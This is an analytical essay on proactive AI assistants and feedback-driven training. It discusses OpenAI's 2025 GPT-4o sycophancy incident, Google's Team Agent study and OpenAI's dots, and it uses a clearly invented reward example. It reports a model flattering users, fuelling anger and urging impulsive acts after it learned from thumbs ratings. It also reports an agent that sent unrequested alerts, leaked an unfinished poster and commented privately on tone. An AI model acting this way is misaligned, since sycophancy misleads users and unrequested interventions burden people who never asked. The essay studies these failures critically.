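On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

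In an invented example of how this can happen, Maya asks whether she should give up her seat and drive through the night instead. A frank answer warns her about the risk, and a flattering one praises her determination. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings would give them 0.5 and 0.9. One change makes the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total. Another, perhaps to the training data, adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score.

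| Changes made | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs only | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Other change only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Either change would pass a test by itself because the frank answer would still win, but together they make the flattering answer win. Similarly, OpenAI says that it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

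### What the checks missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experts try it, and checked its safety. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. The model generally did well on the fixed questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.

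Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. A delayed measure, such as later regret, might have given a different result.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User feedback also helped to reveal the problem, as it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the following weekend. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

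OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was the testers' judgement. This last commitment most directly addresses the mistake in April, when OpenAI gave a warning less weight than quantitative results.

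In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should make flattery less rewarding if people tire of it, but it also carries a risk. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that planned ahead without a penalty served users worst, judged by their initial preferences.

### How far user feedback was to blame

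OpenAI gave two different accounts of ChatGPT's shift toward sycophancy. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, which it called an early assessment, it listed several possible causes, including changes to memory and fresher data, and said user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

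Neither account reports a comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Such a comparison could show whether leaving the data out would have prevented the problem, but not how much of the problem the data caused. In the example above, removing either change lets the frank answer win again, so both changes were necessary. To understand how four changes interact, OpenAI would have to train up to 16 versions, one for each combination.

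A single incident like this can show that a system's safeguards are inadequate, but it is much weaker evidence about which part of the system caused the failure. Here the case against user feedback also rests on experiments, since Williams and colleagues had shown that training on simulated users' approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. It is therefore reasonable to call the thumbs data a probable contributing cause, but not the sole cause.

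The incident may also make such problems look easier to notice than they usually are. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them shared the updated model, so OpenAI quickly received plenty of evidence. If Maya's assistant learned from her alone and slowly became more flattering, nobody else would see the change, and she might like it.

### An agent in the team chat

The most detailed evidence on an assistant that messages people without being asked comes from Google. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which joined more than 20 teams at Google, the researchers' own company. Without a request, it could read team chats and shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people privately. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams,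 who had used it for one week to five months.

Some users called the assistant indispensable, while others ignored it or had to manage it. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. In a channel with 1,500 members, the assistant persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread. One participant said it had found a bug in a way no human would have tried.

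The agent's mistakes took up the time of people who hadn't asked it for anything, whereas a wrong guess in the menu experiments usually took only a glance. The agent treated differences between versions of a document as errors and left comments about them, so a group of developers spent part of the next morning dealing with the alerts. It also tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports. When a participant told colleagues that a poster was going well, it shared a link to the unfinished poster.

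Other interventions changed how people responded to one another, which would make their responses harder to learn from. When two people were happily debating something in the chat, the agent proposed a meeting, so someone had to turn down a colleague. Some people would presumably accept out of politeness, and the system could record that as a success. One participant described a "bystander effect": the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with it, and nobody did. The lack of further messages in the log might then be misread as a sign that the problem was solved.

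The agent also commented privately on people's tone. One participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints, and others moved sensitive conversations to chats it couldn't access. A system that learned from the remaining messages could infer that the team had become more cheerful.

Participants reacted differently when the agent privately objected to something a team member had said. After an engineering lead publicly told it to stop talking, the agent privately asked the lead to give such feedback offline, which impressed a colleague. Another participant was alarmed when the agent privately objected to a teammate's sarcastic joke. An agent with a single preference model for the whole team can't suit both people, and it isn't clear whose instructions should prevail. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

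These interviews are good evidence about people's reasons. One participant stopped paying attention to the agent early on because they had learned not to trust it, a reason that a record of unanswered messages would not include. The interviews are poor evidence of how common such reactions were, because Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both positive and negative opinions, and 11 of the 17 were software engineers. They are also weak evidence of the agent's effects. One participant thought the team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived, but a change in the team's work could also explain that. Researchers could test whether the agent had this effect by counting messages before and after it arrived and comparing the change with that in teams without the agent.

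### Consent to direct messages

Team Agent's designers had tried to prevent unwanted private messages. Everyone signed a consent agreement before the agent joined their team, and each team could keep a list of people who had agreed to receive direct messages. The agent could start private conversations only with people on the list.

One participant still complained that, as far as they could remember, nobody on the team had agreed to these messages. Qadri and colleagues explain that the safeguard depended on how a team's administrator set up the list and told people about it. The list worked much like a permission record, but an administrator could maintain it without each person knowing what it contained. If Maya's employer added her name, the entry would be valid, but the assistant's first message would still surprise her. It would be better to show her the entry and let her change it.

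Another safeguard may have made the agent harder to correct. To protect privacy, the designers kept private conversations out of the context that the agent used in group chats. Some participants found this limiting because they wanted to guide the agent's behavior in the group by telling it something in confidence, as they might with a human project manager. If someone privately asked the agent to stop interrupting the group, it might have carried on.

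### Autonomy in stages

Several participants thought the agent should earn the right to act without being asked. They compared it to a junior colleague, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well. One team did this by limiting the agent to low-risk work in its own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers build such stages into the agent so users don't have to devise them.

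Early mistakes seem to matter more than people predict. In Schiaffino and Amandi's questionnaire, nine in ten people said they would be more tolerant of errors at the beginning, but some of Team Agent's users gave up on it early on. Those who felt they had chosen to try the agent were more patient, and one compared it to a puppy. Someone who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented its unrequested messages from the start. The questionnaire answers suggest doing most of the exploring in the first weeks, but a designer who does this should make sure the person has chosen to take part.

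Success at one kind of task may also be weak evidence of ability at another. A participant observed that the agent was excellent at some things and terrible at others, a combination that is rare in people. If Maya's assistant writes twenty emails that she sends unchanged, she has some reason to give it more freedom in writing emails, but not in interrupting her. Even for emails, twenty successes are limited evidence, because an assistant that gets one email in seven wrong would still write twenty good ones in a row about 5% of the time.

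Qadri and colleagues found that the agent's unrestricted initiative led to its best results, such as finding obscure bugs, and to its worst failures. A team that starts slowly and waits for the agent to prove reliable will therefore miss some of the best results. That seems acceptable when the agent would otherwise interrupt many people, but less so when it can look for bugs quietly and report only what it finds.

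### What OpenAI discloses about dots

OpenAI introduced its dots on 29 September 2026. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. Since late October, dots have also texted some American users updates that may be relevant to them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A dot has the same memory in texts as in the ChatGPT app.

OpenAI says that dots learn what matters to a user, which could mean keeping a written profile, counting replies or retraining a model. The method matters to users like Maya. She could correct a written profile, but a dot that counted replies might learn to send messages she feels obliged to answer.

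The release notes on texting don't describe how a dot decides which updates are worth a text, or what it does when a text goes unanswered. It might write again, wait longer, switch to the app or lower its estimate of the user's interest in the subject. Shared memory would let a dot compare the two channels, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has designed dots to learn from the comparison.

OpenAI was more specific about an earlier product. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) lists three sources for the product's daily updates: the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. Users could also tell ChatGPT what they found useful. The announcement doesn't specify how much weight each source had or whether ignoring an update counted as feedback.

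OpenAI has said more about how people control dots. Its *Introducing dots* has sections on permissions and on reviewing and approving actions. In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a view OpenAI announced in December lets people see a dot's background work and stop or redirect it. These controls apply to tasks, but Maya may want to stop a kind of message without stopping the work behind it.

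Early reviews are favourable. Ortiz, a reporter who had been sceptical of such agents, was astonished by the notifications the dot sent without any instructions. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes the first days with a dot that asked for access to other tools only when a task needed it, which Voorhees found natural rather than annoying. This supports asking for permission when it is needed, because the person can then see the reason for it, but both writers had chosen to try the product and wrote while it was new.

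The next group of users may be less enthusiastic. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, and some employees may feel about them the way Team Agent's reluctant users did. OpenAI could learn a lot by comparing people who sought out a dot with people whose employer supplied one, if it accounted for other differences between the two groups.

### When nobody answers the last message

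Abbas and colleagues tested PITCH, a planning agent, on students. In 109 of the 336 conversations, or about one in three, the student did not answer the agent's last message.

Some of these students had probably lost interest or were resisting the agent, and others may have had nothing left to say. The agent's faults, such as rigidity and a tendency to take its turn too soon, could also end a conversation early.

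A designer can reduce this ambiguity by recording whether a message needed an answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of the 109 unanswered messages were closing remarks, such as "Good luck with the essay", and 49 were questions. Only the 49 questions would then need explaining, and counting all 109 messages would more than double the agent's apparent failures. People can leave a question unanswered for several reasons, but the missing reply is at least relevant. An agent could also avoid much of the problem by ending fewer conversations with a message that sounds like a question.

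### Feedback that people struggle to give

People's feedback to chatbots is often rare and of low quality, and *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers that help explain why. Roughly, a person may not share the chatbot's understanding of the task (common ground), may be unable to check its answer (verifiability), may struggle to put a complaint into words (communication), or may not know how much detail to give (informativeness). People gave better feedback when the system's design helped them with these problems.

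All four could affect Maya. If the assistant tells her that no earlier flight has seats, she can't easily check, so her thumbs-up means only that the answer sounded right. If it writes at a bad time, she may reply "not helpful" without making clear whether she means the timing or the topic. Choosing between "wrong time", "wrong topic" and "already done" would take her a second, and each answer would change a different estimate. But offering the choice would add a question to a message she may not have wanted.

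People also want to know what happened to their feedback. One Team Agent user asked it to respond less and it agreed, but the user didn't know where it had recorded the change. Participants in the SpotMe study wanted to see and correct the assistant's decisions to stay silent as well as its decisions to speak. Otherwise, a wrong silence is hard to detect because there is no message to object to.

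ChatGPT's memory now gives people part of this control. OpenAI describes a background process called dreaming, which combines information from many conversations, including things users never asked ChatGPT to remember. Users can review the results on a summary page. The Decoder reports that they can correct an entry or choose "Don't mention this again." Maya can't tell from that label alone whether ChatGPT will stop using the entry or only stop bringing it up.

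In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Caswell notes that OpenAI also acknowledges the summary may not show everything in the profile. Caswell adds that a wrong assumption is harder to spot than a wrong fact that the user stated. For an assistant that writes first, the missing entries could be the most important ones, because they might determine which messages it never sends. A log of the messages it decided not to send, with a reason for each, would be more useful to Maya than a longer profile. She probably wouldn't read it every day, but she could check it when she expected a message and didn't get one.

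### Trust after a misstep

In one experiment, researchers showed 30 people histories of an assistant's behaviour and asked them to judge it. Their average trust rating started at 4.43. After the assistant made a misstep, the rating recovered only to 3.43.

The participants only read about the misstep and didn't experience it or its consequences. Someone who misses a flight because of an assistant may lose far more trust than they did, while someone who has had months of good help may forgive more than a reader new to the assistant. The result makes lasting damage plausible, but designers shouldn't use the one-point loss to predict how real users will respond.

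If trust does recover slowly, a system should account for that when interpreting silence after a mistake. Suppose the assistant tells Maya the wrong departure time, and she then ignores its next three messages. An effectiveness model that includes only time, channel and wording will attribute her silence to one of those, and the assistant will try new hours, channels and wording on someone who no longer believes it. A better model would include the mistake as a possible cause. The assistant could then correct the error once, send only messages she has asked for, and show the source of each departure time.
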